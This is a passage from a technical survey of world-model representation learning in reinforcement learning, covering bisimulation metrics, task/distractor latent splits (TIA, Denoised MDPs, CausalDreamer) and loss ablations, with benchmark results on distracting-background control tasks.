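When transitions are deterministic, the average distance between states is exactly $c_R/(1-c_T)$ times the average difference in reward. If a sparse task gives a reward of 1 on one step in a thousand and 0 otherwise, two random steps differ in reward about 0.2% of the time. With $c_R = 1$ and $c_T = 0.99$, the average distance is then about 0.2 out of a possible 100, which gives the encoder very little to separate the states with.

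In the opposite failure, distances grow without limit. The target distance depends on the dynamics model's predictions, and nothing in DBC's loss keeps those predictions within the possible range. If the model overstated the distance between next states by 2%, each round of training would multiply the distances by about $0.99 \times 1.02 \approx 1.01$. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong found that DBC's latent states blew up and its policy failed on a sparse-reward version of Cartpole, in which the agent balances a pole on a cart.

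Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong made three repairs:

- Norm constraint: the agent shrinks any latent state that is too long, so that no distance can exceed the theoretical limit.
- Intrinsic reward: the agent earns a capped bonus where its dynamics model predicts badly, which gives the metric some variation in reward and encourages exploration.
- Inverse dynamics: a second network has to infer the action from two successive latent states, so the encoder must keep whatever the agent's actions affect.

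In the sparse Cartpole task, the agent earned reward only while the pole stayed within 1% of the usual angle. DBC struggled, while SAC and the repaired agents solved it. When the observation also included twice as many random numbers as real readings, SAC failed too, but the version with the norm constraint and intrinsic reward still succeeded. On Mountain Car, where an underpowered car must rock its way up a hill, every method without intrinsic reward scored close to zero. DBC with intrinsic reward but no norm constraint was unstable and failed. Adding inverse dynamics made learning faster and steadier.

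The same pattern held with images. On a sparse-reward Cartpole task from the Control Suite with natural video in the background, DBC made no progress, while the repaired agent learned. On Cheetah Run with video, the repaired agent beat DBC and learned slightly faster than SAC.

These repairs weaken the claim that reward must decide what a world model represents. Inverse dynamics doesn't use reward, and Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong added it because reward can fail to keep latent states distinct. The Mountain Car result is harder to interpret because the bonus may have helped mainly by improving exploration. An agent that never reaches the top of the hill gets no useful reward, whatever its encoder does.

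### Other metrics, and one inside Dreamer

DBC also departs from the theory in ways that more reward wouldn't fix. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong point out that DBC uses one distance for latent states and another for predicted next states, and replaces the true dynamics with a learned model. The proofs that a unique metric exists don't cover these choices.

Luo and colleagues add that an on-policy metric can fail to discard the background even when the policy is optimal. For example, two actions may be equally good when one gives a reward now and the other gives an equivalent reward later. An optimal policy could take the first action in front of a red wall and the second in front of a blue one. The immediate rewards would then differ, so the metric could place two images of the same task state apart. The guarantee holds only if the policy itself ignores the background, which the metric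 was supposed to help it do.

Three later methods estimate the distance differently. MICo (Castro and co-authors, 2021) drops the Wasserstein term and compares sampled next states directly. This takes less computation, but if a state can lead to two different outcomes, two samples from it will often differ, so a state can be at a positive distance from itself. SimSR (2022) measures the angle between latent states and takes its next states from a learned model. RAP (2022) corrects the reward term for the randomness of the policy's actions. A further variant drops reward altogether and compares states by what the agent can control.

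These methods use their dynamics models only to train the encoder, not to plan. *Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models* (2024), which criticised DreamerPro for leaving reward out of its representation, adds a bisimulation loss to a Dreamer-style agent. Its model, the Hybrid RSSM, is named after the recurrent state-space model that Dreamer uses to carry its latent state forward. Training hides blocks of the input across space and time, and the model has to recover the latent features of the missing parts without reconstructing pixels. The bisimulation loss pushes the distances between latent states to reflect reward. The paper reports large gains over earlier agents on control tasks with distracting backgrounds, including robot manipulation. But DreamerPro had already gained a great deal by dropping pixel reconstruction, and the Hybrid RSSM also adds masking, so the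 gains can't all be attributed to the bisimulation loss.

### The 2025 audit

By 2025 these methods differed in so many details that one could learn little about the metric itself from their scores. Luo and colleagues compared five of them (DBC, DBC with the norm constraint, MICo, RAP and SimSR) against SAC and DeepMDP in 370 combinations of task and noise. Of these, 200 used joint readings with random numbers appended, on 20 tasks with ten noise settings each, and 84 used images, on 14 tasks with six kinds of background. Another 30 used a harder form of noise on the joint readings, and the remaining 56 tested agents on backgrounds they hadn't seen in training.

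This table gives average scores out of 1,000 over the 14 image tasks, calculated from the per-task results for four of the six backgrounds.

| Method | Plain | Grayscale video | Colour video | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 675 | 654 | 645 | 497 |
| DeepMDP | 699 | 661 | 560 | 529 |
| DBC | 513 | 288 | 259 | 384 |
| DBC with norm constraint | 692 | 481 | 470 | 465 |
| MICo | 707 | 709 | 695 | 526 |
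| RAP | 801 | 726 | 618 | 618 |
| SimSR | 675 | 649 | 615 | 564 |

DBC came last on every background, and Luo and colleagues found it was consistently the worst method on the joint readings too. Each score for a single task averages only five runs, and the runs varied widely, so small gaps in the table mean little. But DBC's gap is large, and with grayscale video it scored less than half as much as SAC, which has no bisimulation loss. Luo and colleagues note that Manan Tomar and co-authors had already found in 2021 that a reward-and-transition baseline beat DBC.

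In the same table, grayscale video lowered SAC's score by only 21 points on average, yet most earlier papers on these metrics had tested on it. Colour video hurt several methods more. Random noise was the hardest setting overall, the reverse of the 2018 Atari result. Luo and colleagues suggest that the difference between the games and the Control Suite may explain this.

When agents observe joint readings, the usual test is to append more random numbers to the input or make those numbers larger. Appending up to 128 numbers, or raising their standard deviation to 8, lowered scores moderately and hardly affected the best methods. A harder test multiplied the combined vector of readings and noise by a fixed random matrix, so that every input mixed the two. The matrix is invertible, so an agent could in principle undo the mixing, but all the agents got much worse as the noise grew. DeepMDP and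 SimSR did relatively well.

On new backgrounds, still images were harder than video for all the agents, as in the Distracting Control Suite. SAC lost little on unseen grayscale videos, so Luo and colleagues question whether that test needs a metric loss.

### What made the good methods good

RAP did best on most image tasks and SimSR on most tasks with joint readings, but the details suggest that this wasn't a success for the metrics. RAP's published settings give the angular part of its distance a weight of one in a million, which, according to Luo and colleagues, almost switches off metric learning. RAP also used a lower learning rate than most of the other methods and a latent state twice as long. Either could account for some of its lead, though Luo and colleagues didn't test this.

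SimSR trains its encoder with a self-prediction loss as well as the metric, and it performed much worse when Luo and colleagues removed the self-prediction loss. SimSR also rescales every latent state to the same length, so they added layer normalization, a similar step, to the other methods. On Finger Turn Hard, in which a robot finger has to rotate a body to a target, DeepMDP's score rose from 168 to 926, against 917 for SimSR. On Walker Run it rose from 348 to 776. DBC improved from 24 to 343 on Walker Run but stayed below 100 on Finger Turn Hard. With normalization, DeepMDP performed about as well as SimSR without using a metric.

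### Measuring the filter directly

Scores can't show whether an encoder ignores distractors, because an agent can also fail through poor exploration or an unstable policy. Luo and colleagues therefore introduced the denoising factor, which compares two averages. The positive score, Pos, is the average distance between the latent states of two observations that share a task state but have different distractors. The negative score, Neg, is the average distance between the latent states of two observations picked at random from the agent's experience. The denoising factor is

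$$\mathrm{DF} = \frac{\mathrm{Neg} - \mathrm{Pos}}{\mathrm{Neg} + \mathrm{Pos}}$$

If changing the background moves the latent state by 1 on average and switching to a random observation moves it by 3, the factor is $(3-1)/(3+1) = 0.5$. The factor is 1 for an encoder that ignores distractors completely and 0 for one that reacts as much to a new background as to a random new observation.

A high factor doesn't mean that the encoder has kept everything the task needs. An encoder that recorded only the cheetah's speed would score a perfect 1, because the background would never change its output. An encoder that collapsed to a single point would have no score, because both averages would be zero. The factor also depends on the policy, so comparing the factors of agents that behave differently is unreliable. An agent that keeps returning to similar poses under different noise, for example, can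 get an inflated score.

To get around this, Luo and colleagues designed an isolated setting. A SAC agent learns the task with its own encoder and collects all the data. A second encoder trains on that data with one chosen loss and does not affect the agent's behavior. Every method therefore trains on data from the same kind of agent, and any filtering in the second encoder comes from the chosen loss. On six tasks with joint readings, they compared the metrics with self-prediction alone and with self-prediction plus reward prediction.

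The metrics filtered out some noise on their own, but self-prediction alone filtered better. Adding reward prediction to self-prediction improved the denoising factor only slightly, and adding a metric loss generally didn't help. Layer normalization raised the factor substantially for the self-prediction encoders but only modestly for the metrics. The metric method DBC was also slower on images, where its updates took about twice as long as SAC's, while DeepMDP's took 1.4 times as long.

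This is a serious problem for the strong content claim, because the losses designed to select content by reward filtered out distractors less well than a loss with no reward term. Reward still affected the data, since the SAC agent that collected it was learning the task, but no reward gradients reached the self-prediction encoder. The result fits the signal claim, with predictability as the relevance signal.

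It may not extend to driving videos, because the distractors in these tasks were new random numbers at every step. A loss that favours predictable content discards such noise much more readily than smooth traffic. In theory, the bisimulation metric discards both, because neither affects the reward.

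## Splitting the latent state into task and background (2021–2026)

Self-prediction and bisimulation metrics both work by keeping the background out of the latent state. But a model can store the background traffic without harm if the policy doesn't read that part of the state. Since 2021, several methods have kept the reconstruction loss and divided the latent state into parts that must together reconstruct the whole image, with the policy reading only the part meant for the task. The reconstruction loss is the same whichever part encodes the cheetah, so the split has to depend on some other signal, mainly the reward or the agent's actions.

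### Task Informed Abstractions

Fu and colleagues built Task Informed Abstractions (TIA) to repair the weakness they had measured in Dreamer. TIA trains two recurrent world models side by side, a task model with latent state $z^+$ and a distractor model with latent state $z^-$. It rests on four assumptions:

- The image depends on both $z^+$ and $z^-$.
- The reward depends only on $z^+$.
- $z^-$ contains no information about the reward.
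- Each part evolves on its own, so $p(z_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t) = p(z^+_{t+1} \mid z^+_t, a_t)\, p(z^-_{t+1} \mid z^-_t, a_t)$.

The action appears in both factors, whereas in an exogenous block MDP it appears only in the factor for the task state. In principle, then, the distractor part may include things that the agent controls, as long as they don't reveal the reward. Reward alone determines what belongs in each part, so TIA is a fairly literal implementation of the content claim.

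The two models maximise two objectives:

$$J^+ = \mathbb{E}\sum_t \Big[\ln q(x_t \mid z_t^+, z_t^-) + \ln q(r_t \mid z_t^+) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}_t^+\Big]$$

$$J^- = \mathbb{E}\sum_t \Big[\ln q(x_t \mid z_t^+, z_t^-) + \lambda_O \ln q(x_t \mid z_t^-) - \lambda_R \max_q \ln q(r_t \mid z_t^-) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}_t^-\Big]$$

The task model's objective $J^+$ is the same as Dreamer's, except that both models reconstruct the image together. Each has a decoder that produces a picture and three extra numbers per pixel. A small layer turns each pixel's six extra numbers into a mask value $M$ between 0 and 1, and the final image is $M\hat{x}^+ + (1-M)\hat{x}^-$. Where $M$ is close to 1, the pixel comes mostly from the task model's picture, $\hat{x}^+$.

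The distractor model has two further terms. The one with weight $\lambda_R$ is adversarial. A reward head learns to predict the reward from $z^-$, while the distractor model learns to make those predictions worse. The head gets several updates for each update of the distractor model. An empty $z^-$ would satisfy this term trivially, because it reveals nothing about the reward and the task model can draw the whole image. Fu and colleagues therefore added a third decoder, with weight $\lambda_O$, that has to redraw the entire image from $z^-$ alone.

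These two terms conflict. The extra decoder encourages $z^-$ to encode everything, including the animal, while the adversarial term removes only information that helps predict the reward. The policy trains entirely on sequences that the task model predicts, so it cannot use information that is only in $z^-$.

The weight $\lambda_R$ has to be very large. If a reward head always predicts the average reward, its loss is above the minimum by half the variance of the reward. When rewards have a standard deviation of 0.1, that is 0.005 nats, so removing all reward information can improve the adversarial term by at most 0.005 nats before weighting. The weight of 20,000 that Fu and colleagues used on Cheetah Run raises this to 100 nats, about the size of the background's share of the pixel loss in the earlier invented example. But if the agent is doing badly and its rewards have a standard deviation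 of only 0.01, the same weight gives 1 nat.

### How well TIA did

In ManyWorld, the block-moving environment, TIA scored 246 with either one or two distractors, while Dreamer scored 243 with one and 217 with two. TIA's task model reconstructed the blue block and the goal, and its distractor model reconstructed the yellow and green blocks. When Fu and colleagues tested the agents with three distractors, the TIA agent trained with two scored 233, but the TIA agent trained with one scored 186, below the 198 of the Dreamer agent trained with one.

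This table gives Control Suite scores, with standard deviations, for agents trained and tested on the same kind of background. TIA's two models together had as many parameters as Dreamer's single model.

| Task | Dreamer, driving videos | TIA, driving videos | Dreamer, white noise | TIA, white noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper Stand | 184 ± 162 | 596 ± 234 | 770 ± 205 | 745 ± 76 |
| Walker Run | 520 ± 84 | 625 ± 65 | 738 ± 27 | 697 ± 44 |
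| Cheetah Run | 326 ± 97 | 557 ± 168 | 755 ± 67 | 734 ± 163 |

With driving videos in the background, TIA recovered 57%, 51% and 42% of the score that Dreamer had lost on the three tasks. It gained nothing with white noise, which had hurt Dreamer much less. The scores with videos varied widely between runs. Over five runs each, Fu and colleagues found p-values of 0.014 on Hopper, 0.052 on Walker and 0.061 on Cheetah, so only the Hopper result is significant at the usual 5% level. They attributed the variation to the 737 background clips, which the agents saw only about 1,000 times in all. With 16 clips, the scores on Cheetah Run varied much less and TIA's lead was clear.

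Fu and colleagues tested seven more Control Suite tasks. TIA narrowed the gap on Hopper Hop and Reacher Easy, and the gap was already small on Walker Stand and Walker Walk. Neither agent solved Cartpole Swingup or Cup Catch, which Fu and colleagues attributed to the small objects and the incomplete view of the state.

The experimenters had added all of these distractors themselves, so Fu and colleagues also tried six Atari games, whose screens are cluttered by design. They picked games on which DreamerV2, the version of Dreamer for Atari, did much worse than model-free agents or people. TIA beat DreamerV2 substantially after 100 million steps. On Demon Attack, Robotank and Yars Revenge, it matched or beat two model-free agents, DQN and Rainbow, that had trained for twice as long. In Robotank, the task model's picture kept the crosshair and the enemy radar and dropped the ground texture. The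 comparison was less even than on the Control Suite, though, because TIA's task model was as large as DreamerV2's whole model, with 20 million parameters, and the distractor model added another 12 million.

### What the distractor part still contains

Fu and colleagues checked whether the split had worked by tracking the loss of both reward heads during training. The task model's head stayed slightly above 0.92 nats, the lowest possible loss under their likelihood, while the distractor model's head did about as badly as guessing the running average of the reward. This is good evidence that the reward was hard to predict from $z^-$, although it comes from the same head that the distractor model was trained against. A new network trained to predict the reward from the finished $z^-$ would have been a stricter test.

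Even if $z^-$ can't be used to predict the reward, it can still hold information the task requires. In Reacher Easy, a two-jointed arm has to reach a ball placed at random, and the reward depends on the distance between them. The arm's position alone is a poor predictor of the reward because the ball could be anywhere, so $z^-$ can hold that position and still reveal little about the reward. When Wang and colleagues trained TIA on this task with video backgrounds, it put the robot's position into the distractor part and the background into the task part. Fu and colleagues had counted Reacher Easy among TIA's successes, and Wang and colleagues used the settings they recommended, so results may vary a good deal between runs.

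According to Fu and colleagues, TIA can fail in two ways. In the first, the distractor model takes over the whole reconstruction. The task model then contains nothing useful, so the policy acts almost at random and collects nearly uninformative rewards. This failure sustains itself because the adversarial term needs informative rewards to push the animal out of $z^-$. In the second, the task model takes over the reconstruction. TIA then behaves like a Dreamer agent with a smaller model, and its score on the walker stays in the low 400s. The remedy for the first failure is to raise $\lambda_R$ or lower $\lambda_O$, and the remedy for the second is to raise $\lambda_O$.

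One pair of weights worked for all six Atari games. On the Control Suite the right values depended on the task, and $\lambda_O$ ranged from 0.25 on the walker tasks to 2.5 on Finger Spin. Someone has to find these values by training on the task and inspecting what each model reconstructs, so the person tuning the weights supplies part of the knowledge of what matters. Even with the recommended values, Wang and colleagues saw the scores of some TIA runs drop suddenly midway through training. These drops often came with a spike in the adversarial loss, after which $z^-$ degenerated.

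Fu and colleagues suspected that TIA is robust because its reward signal has little noise, and that it might do worse where reward is very sparse. They did not test this, but the arithmetic above supports it. If a task gives a reward of 1 on one step in a thousand, the adversarial term is at most about 10 nats at a weight of 20,000, and it is zero until the agent finds some reward. DBC has the same weakness.

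### Denoised MDPs

Wang and colleagues replaced the adversarial game with a rule about which part receives the action. Their method, Denoised MDP, starts from the grid in the curtain example, which sorts information by whether the agent can control it and whether it is relevant to reward. The simpler version has two latent states, $z^+$ and $z^-$. The next value of $z^+$ depends on the current $z^+$ and the action, while the next value of $z^-$ depends only on the current $z^-$. The reward is the sum of two terms, one predicted from each state. The agent can't affect the $z^-$ term, so that term adds the same expected amount under every policy, and the policy can train on $z^+$ and its reward term alone.

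A fuller version adds a third latent state for things like the startled bird, which the agent affects but which don't affect the reward. This third state may depend on everything else, but nothing else may depend on it.

The structure alone doesn't force anything out of $z^+$, which could hold the whole scene and still fit the data. Wang and colleagues therefore look for the fit in which $z^+$ carries the least information about the images, given the actions. The KL term for $z^+$ is an upper bound on that information, so penalising the information amounts to giving this KL term extra weight. In practice, the two-part version minimises

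$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{recon}} + \alpha\big(\mathrm{KL}^+ + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}^-\big),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{recon}}$ covers both the image and the reward, and $\beta$ is here a number between 0 and 1 that makes information cheaper to store in $z^-$.

An invented example shows how this sorts a scene. Let $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.125$, the value of $\beta$ that Wang and colleagues used in their robot experiments. Suppose each new frame of traffic contains 40 unpredictable nats, with or without the action. Storing them adds a penalty of 40 in $z^+$ or 5 in $z^-$, so the traffic goes to $z^-$. Suppose the cheetah's next pose contains 4 unpredictable nats if the model is given the action and 64 if it isn't. The penalty is 4 in $z^+$ or 8 in $z^-$, so the pose goes to $z^+$. If the figure without the action were only 16 nats, the penalty in $z^-$ would be 2 and the pose would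 go there too. A lower $\beta$ moves more of the background out of $z^+$ but raises the risk of moving the body out too.

This sorting does not use reward, apart from the reward loss inside $\mathcal{L}_{\text{recon}}$. Only the version with the third latent state uses reward to decide what to drop, and Wang and colleagues did not use it for their main results. It took longer to train (26 hours against 23 on the same machine) and often did slightly worse on Cheetah Run, perhaps because it has more components to fit. The version used for the main results keeps anything controllable, useful or not, and distractors that the agent causes remain a problem for both TIA and Denoised MDPs. The main results support the signal claim, with the agent's actions as the relevance signal.

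The scores are averages over Cheetah Run, Walker Walk and Reacher Easy, with five runs per task and models of nearly equal size. CURL in this table is a model-free agent that also trains its encoder to match differently cropped copies of an image.

| Background | Dreamer | TIA | Denoised MDP | DBC | CURL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 849 ± 137 | 770 ± 97 | 801 ± 97 | 297 ± 73 | 417 ± 183 |
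| Video | 228 ± 103 | 407 ± 225 | 598 ± 118 | 188 ± 67 | 478 ± 114 |
| Video that also affects the reward | 212 ± 90 | 261 ± 200 | 563 ± 143 | 80 ± 36 | 354 ± 120 |
| Video and a shaking camera | 99 ± 28 | 152 ± 161 | 254 ± 114 | 68 ± 38 | 390 ± 65 |

The third row is an example of the brightness bonus from the introduction's table of features. In Cheetah Run, for instance, Wang and colleagues added the brightness of a patch of the video to the speed reading that sets the reward. Compared with their scores on ordinary video, Denoised MDP scored 6% lower, TIA 36% lower and DBC 57% lower. A method that keeps whatever predicts reward has to keep the brightness too. This is the clearest case in which reward is the wrong criterion for what a model should represent and controllability is a better one.

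TIA fails for a different reason when the camera shakes. A mask can combine separate images of the body and the background, but a camera movement shifts both at once, so neither image can account for it alone. CURL did best here, and Wang and colleagues point out that its random cropping in effect gives the agent advance knowledge of what the disturbance looks like.

Denoised MDP's lead also depends on how the agent learns its policy. The world-model scores in the table come from agents that trained the policy by sending gradients back through the model's predictions, as Dreamer does. When Wang and colleagues instead trained the policy with SAC on the same kind of latent state, Denoised MDP scored 310 and TIA scored 318 with video.

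Wang and colleagues used RoboDesk, a simulated robot arm at a desk, to put all four kinds of information into one scene. The arm has to press a green button that tints a television green, and the reward depends partly on how green the screen is. The television also plays natural video, the lights flicker and the camera shakes. TIA failed to separate anything. The $z^+$ of Denoised MDP tracked the arm, the button, its light and the tint of the screen, and its $z^-$ tracked the video, the camera and the lighting. Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned each encoder on labelled images to infer the arm's joint positions. Denoised MDP had the lowest error among the encoders that take one frame at a time, for training sets from 5,000 to 150,000 images.

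*Iso-Dream*, by Pan, Zhu and colleagues, also separates controllable from uncontrollable change, but with an inverse model. Later comparisons were less favorable to TIA and Denoised MDP. *Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models* compared them and DreamerV3 with its own agent on two robot-manipulation tasks, with images of real homes as backgrounds. On Lift Cube, after 100,000 training steps, TIA scored 274 ± 173 and Denoised MDP 155 ± 71. On Turn Faucet, neither method's split helped. TIA scored 47 ± 23 and Denoised MDP 71 ± 27, both below DreamerV3's 138 ± 83. The TIA and Denoised MDP scores average only three runs, too few to rank the two methods reliably.

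Dropping everything the agent can't control also faces a theoretical objection. Jha and colleagues cite a proof from the 2023 method IFactor that a policy needs all reward-relevant variables, including the uncontrollable ones. For example, the effect of a red light on a driver's reward depends on whether the car moves. Wang and colleagues' definition allows for this, because such a reward isn't a sum of two separate terms, and the model can fit it only by putting the light into $z^+$. Training may not put it there, though. The reward loss is tiny next to the penalty for storing information, so leaving the light in $z^-$ could lower the total loss even if the model then mispredicts the reward.

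### Sorting a finished model by reward

TIA and Denoised MDPs separate the task from the background while training the world model. CausalDreamer, which Jha and colleagues published in October 2026, separates them afterwards. They started from the 350-million-parameter world model of MMBench2, a collection of control tasks and games. The model follows the Dreamer 4 recipe. They froze its tokenizer, a network trained by reconstruction that compresses each video frame into 4,096 numbers.

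Four small networks then each take all 4,096 numbers as input and output 1,024, so the new latent state is the same size as the old one. The four groups of outputs correspond to the four cells of Wang and colleagues' grid. The networks for the two controllable groups also receive the last action, and a reward predictor uses only the two reward-relevant groups. Another network reconstructs the tokenizer's output from all four groups. The loss is the reconstruction error plus 0.1 times the reward prediction loss. Jha and colleagues then froze these networks too and trained the existing dynamics model, which predicts the next frame, on the new latent state for 30,000 steps.

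The agent plans in four rounds. In each round, it samples 256 action sequences of 32 steps, keeps the 32 with the highest predicted reward, and resamples around them. Scores run from 0 for random actions to 1 for an expert. The "matched control" is the original model after the same amount of further training on the tokenizer's own output. The averages for the three kinds of changed task come from the per-task scores.

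| Tasks | Original model | Matched control | CausalDreamer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tasks from the training data | 0.175 | 0.167 | 0.199 |
| 2 with recoloured backgrounds | 0.088 | – | 0.246 |
| 1 with a different object | 0.005 | – | 0.222 |
| 3 with a different maze | 0.432 | – | 0.377 |
| 4 new environments | 0.028 | – | −0.055 |

These are small differences between weak agents. Most of the gain on the ten familiar tasks comes from Finger Turn Easy. Without it, the averages are 0.195 for CausalDreamer and 0.187 for the original model. Jha and colleagues ran 20 episodes per task (the matched control's average covers ten) and no significance tests. They gave no results for the matched control on the changed tasks, so further training alone could explain some of the gain on those tasks. Recolouring the background did little harm to the original model, whose score fell from 0.120 to 0.088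 on Cup Catch and rose from 0.067 to 0.087 on Finger Turn Easy.

In a more direct test, Jha and colleagues rendered the same simulated states with both backgrounds and measured where the latent state changed. The two reward-irrelevant groups held 79% of the change on Cup Catch and 74% on Finger Turn Easy, compared with 50% if the change had spread evenly. The shares in the corresponding parts of the tokenizer's output were 44% and 46%. So the reward loss moved the background towards the groups meant for it, though about a quarter of the change stayed in the other groups. The researchers didn't test whether the content that matters stays in the reward-relevant groups, and their loss doesn't penalise reward information elsewhere.

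This sorting is only weakly linked to the planning scores because the planner doesn't use it. The dynamics model's own reward head scores the candidate plans and reads all four groups, and every group can attend to the action. In TIA and Denoised MDPs, the policy never receives $z^-$, whereas CausalDreamer labels the background but still passes it on. Jha and colleagues say the next step is to restrict what the dynamics model can read.

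CausalDreamer is mild counter-evidence to the formation claim. Its tokenizer was trained without reward and still held information that a small network could later arrange by reward. Reward did influence the rest of the system, since the dynamics model was trained with a reward loss and much of the data came from expert policies.

It has less bearing on the content claim, because reward arranged the latent state without removing anything from it. The four groups have to rebuild everything the tokenizer stored, and they can't add anything about the scene that it left out. The tokenizer stores 4,096 numbers per frame, which may be enough for both body and background, whereas the Dreamer agents that Wang and colleagues trained on the Control Suite had a latent state of 253. If a tokenizer had used its capacity on traffic and lost the cheetah, sorting by reward afterwards couldn't recover it.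 Jha and colleagues couldn't have detected such a loss, because their scenes were recoloured but had no moving video.

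## Which loss builds the model and which chooses its content (2020–2025)

Most of the agents described so far train their encoders on several losses at once, so it's unclear from their scores what each loss contributes. Retraining the agent with one loss removed and everything else unchanged, called an ablation, can help. A world model's losses must keep the encoder from collapsing, which means giving many different images the same latent state. They must also determine which differences between images the latent state records. An agent trained without reward may fail only because its encoder collapsed, so its failure doesn't prove that reward determined what the latent state recorded.

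### A simple agent, one loss at a time

Tomar, Mishra and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Representations for Pixel-Based Control*, built an agent with as few parts as possible. They started from SAC, whose encoder here turns three stacked frames into a latent state $z_t$ of 50 numbers. They then added a network $\hat P$ that predicts the next latent state and a network $\hat R$ that predicts the reward from that prediction:

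$$\mathcal{L} = \big(z_{t+1} - \hat P(z_t, a_t)\big)^2 + \big(r_t - \hat R(\hat P(z_t, a_t))\big)^2$$

The first term is a self-prediction loss and the second is a reward prediction loss, weighted equally. Gradients from SAC's critic, the network that estimates future reward, also train the encoder. The agent uses no decoder, bisimulation metric or random cropping.

They tested it on six Control Suite tasks with driving videos in the background, with five runs per task. The videos lowered its scores only slightly, and it did better than Dreamer on most tasks. Adding a loss for reconstructing the whole image lowered the scores.

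Without the reward prediction loss, the agent did much worse. Tomar and colleagues attribute this to collapse, since the next latent state is trivial to predict if every image has the same one. Without the self-prediction loss, scores fell only slightly on most tasks, with the largest drop on Cartpole.

This seems to support the formation claim, but the critic in this experiment still learned from reward, and its gradients still reached the encoder. According to Tomar and colleagues, the critic's signal is enough on plain backgrounds but very noisy on video backgrounds, especially early in training. The experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that a reward-trained critic could not stop the self-prediction loss from collapsing the encoder.

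Tomar and colleagues also tried a contrastive version of the self-prediction loss, in which the model has to distinguish the true next latent state from those of other examples. An encoder that gives the same output for every image can't do this, and the collapse went away. But without reward prediction, the scores were still far below those of the full agent. This is better evidence for the content claim, because the encoder had kept some information, but apparently not what the task needed. One possible reason is that the traffic makes it easy to tell two images apart, so a contrastive loss encourages the encoder to keep it. They didn't measure what the encoder held.

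A designer's knowledge of the task can partly replace reward in deciding what a model represents. In the standard tasks the body is always in the middle of the image, so random cropping removes only background. Tomar and colleagues tested SAC with cropping on Cheetah Run and Walker Walk, and its average normalised score fell from 0.34 to 0.30 when they moved the body to one side and to 0.23 when they zoomed out. SAC with image flipping, which removes no background, scored 0.27, 0.29 and 0.23 in the same three settings. The standard deviations were about 0.1, so only the general direction is informative.

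### One variable for the reward, every joint for the action

In another ablation, Tomar and colleagues replaced the reward network with a linear predictor, which can only take a weighted sum of the numbers in the latent state. The encoder didn't collapse, but scores dropped significantly.

Their explanation resembles Fu and colleagues' humanoid example, in which the centre of mass is enough to predict the reward but good actions depend on every joint. A nonlinear reward predictor can discard the information about the joints itself, so the latent state can still keep it for the policy. With a linear predictor, the encoder has to do most of the reward computation, and it may discard that information in the process.

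The example is a good argument against using immediate reward as the only target, but it may not explain this result. A weighted sum constrains only one direction in a latent state of 50 numbers, and the critic also needs information about the joints to estimate future reward. Tomar and colleagues did not check whether the latent state still encoded the joints, and the linear predictor may have done badly because the reward is hard to express as a weighted sum.

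Tomar and colleagues tried predicting rewards further ahead, a possible remedy if immediate reward is too narrow a target. In a recurrent version of their model, longer horizons lowered the scores on all six tasks.

They also tried using the critic's value estimate for the real next state as a target, training the transition network so that the critic would give the predicted state the same value. This did worse than the simple agent, with or without reward prediction, probably because the critic's estimates are noisy when there are distractors. With a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards of up to 1 per step, values can reach 100, so a critic that is off by 5% of that range makes an error five times the largest possible reward.

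### Cutting gradients in Dreamer

Hafner and colleagues ran the corresponding ablation on DreamerV3 across 14 varied tasks, blocking either the reward and value gradients or the reconstruction gradients from shaping the latent state. The agent depended mostly on the reconstruction gradients, and the reward and value gradients improved its scores on only some of the tasks.

An earlier test on DreamerV2 gave a similar result for reward. In *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020), stopping the reward gradients raised the score on 15 tasks, lowered it on 22 and made no difference on 18. The paper suggests that representations not specific to past rewards may generalise better to new situations.

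These results count against the formation claim, because a useful model formed without reward gradients. They barely test the content claim, because none of Dreamer's benchmarks has natural video in the background.

Dreamer's KL term also filters out detail without using reward. Hafner and colleagues explain that earlier versions needed a heavy weight on this term for three-dimensional scenes full of unnecessary detail, and a light one for games in which a single pixel may matter. A heavier weight pushes the latent state towards what the model can predict, so the engineer who set it in those versions was deciding how much detail to keep.

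### Models that only have to get the values right

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, take the opposite approach to Dreamer's. They argue that an agent with limited capacity should learn a model that is accurate only for the calculations it will use the model for. In many planning methods, the main calculation is the Bellman operator of a policy $\pi$:

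$$\mathcal{T}_\pi[v](s) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(s, A) + \gamma\, v(S')\big]$$

Here $A$ is the action that the policy picks in state $s$, $S'$ is the next state, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $v$ is any function that gives each state a number. The operator takes a guess of each state's value and returns an updated guess, which is the immediate reward plus the discounted guess for the next state. Repeating the update leads to the policy's true value function.

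A model consists of a reward function and transition probabilities, so each model has its own operator. Grimm and colleagues choose some policies, $\Pi$, and some functions, $\mathcal{V}$. They call two models $m$ and $\tilde m$ value equivalent for that choice if

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v = \tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v \quad \text{for all } \pi \in \Pi \text{ and all } v \in \mathcal{V}.$$

In the two-state task from the discussion of bisimulation, every action leads to state B, and with a discount factor of 0.9 the values of A and B are 9 and 10. Suppose that the wall behind them is red or blue with equal probability at each step, and that a model always predicts red. If the value function gives A 9 and B 10 whatever the wall's color, both the true model and the wrong one update A to $0 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9$. The two models are value equivalent for this function, although the wrong one mispredicts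 about half of all future images.

A designer who planned to reward red walls would need to add a second function, equal to 1 when the wall is red and 0 when it is blue. The true model updates this function in A to $0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$, but the wrong model updates it to 0.9, so the two models are no longer equivalent.

Adding policies or functions can only shrink the set of acceptable models, and if the sets include every policy and every function, only a perfect model is left. Grimm and colleagues also give an upper bound on the degrees of freedom that remain. A problem with 100 states and 4 actions has 39,600 free transition probabilities. After matching 10 independent value functions under 4 independent policies, a model can still have up to 36,000 degrees of freedom. With 100 functions it has none. An agent that needs only a few value functions can therefore use a model that is wrong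 about most of the environment and perform no worse.

They also prove that a model fitted to predict transitions as accurately as possible may not be value equivalent, even when its model class contains one that is. Dreamer's problem with traffic is similar, since its model uses its capacity to represent details that are irrelevant to the task.

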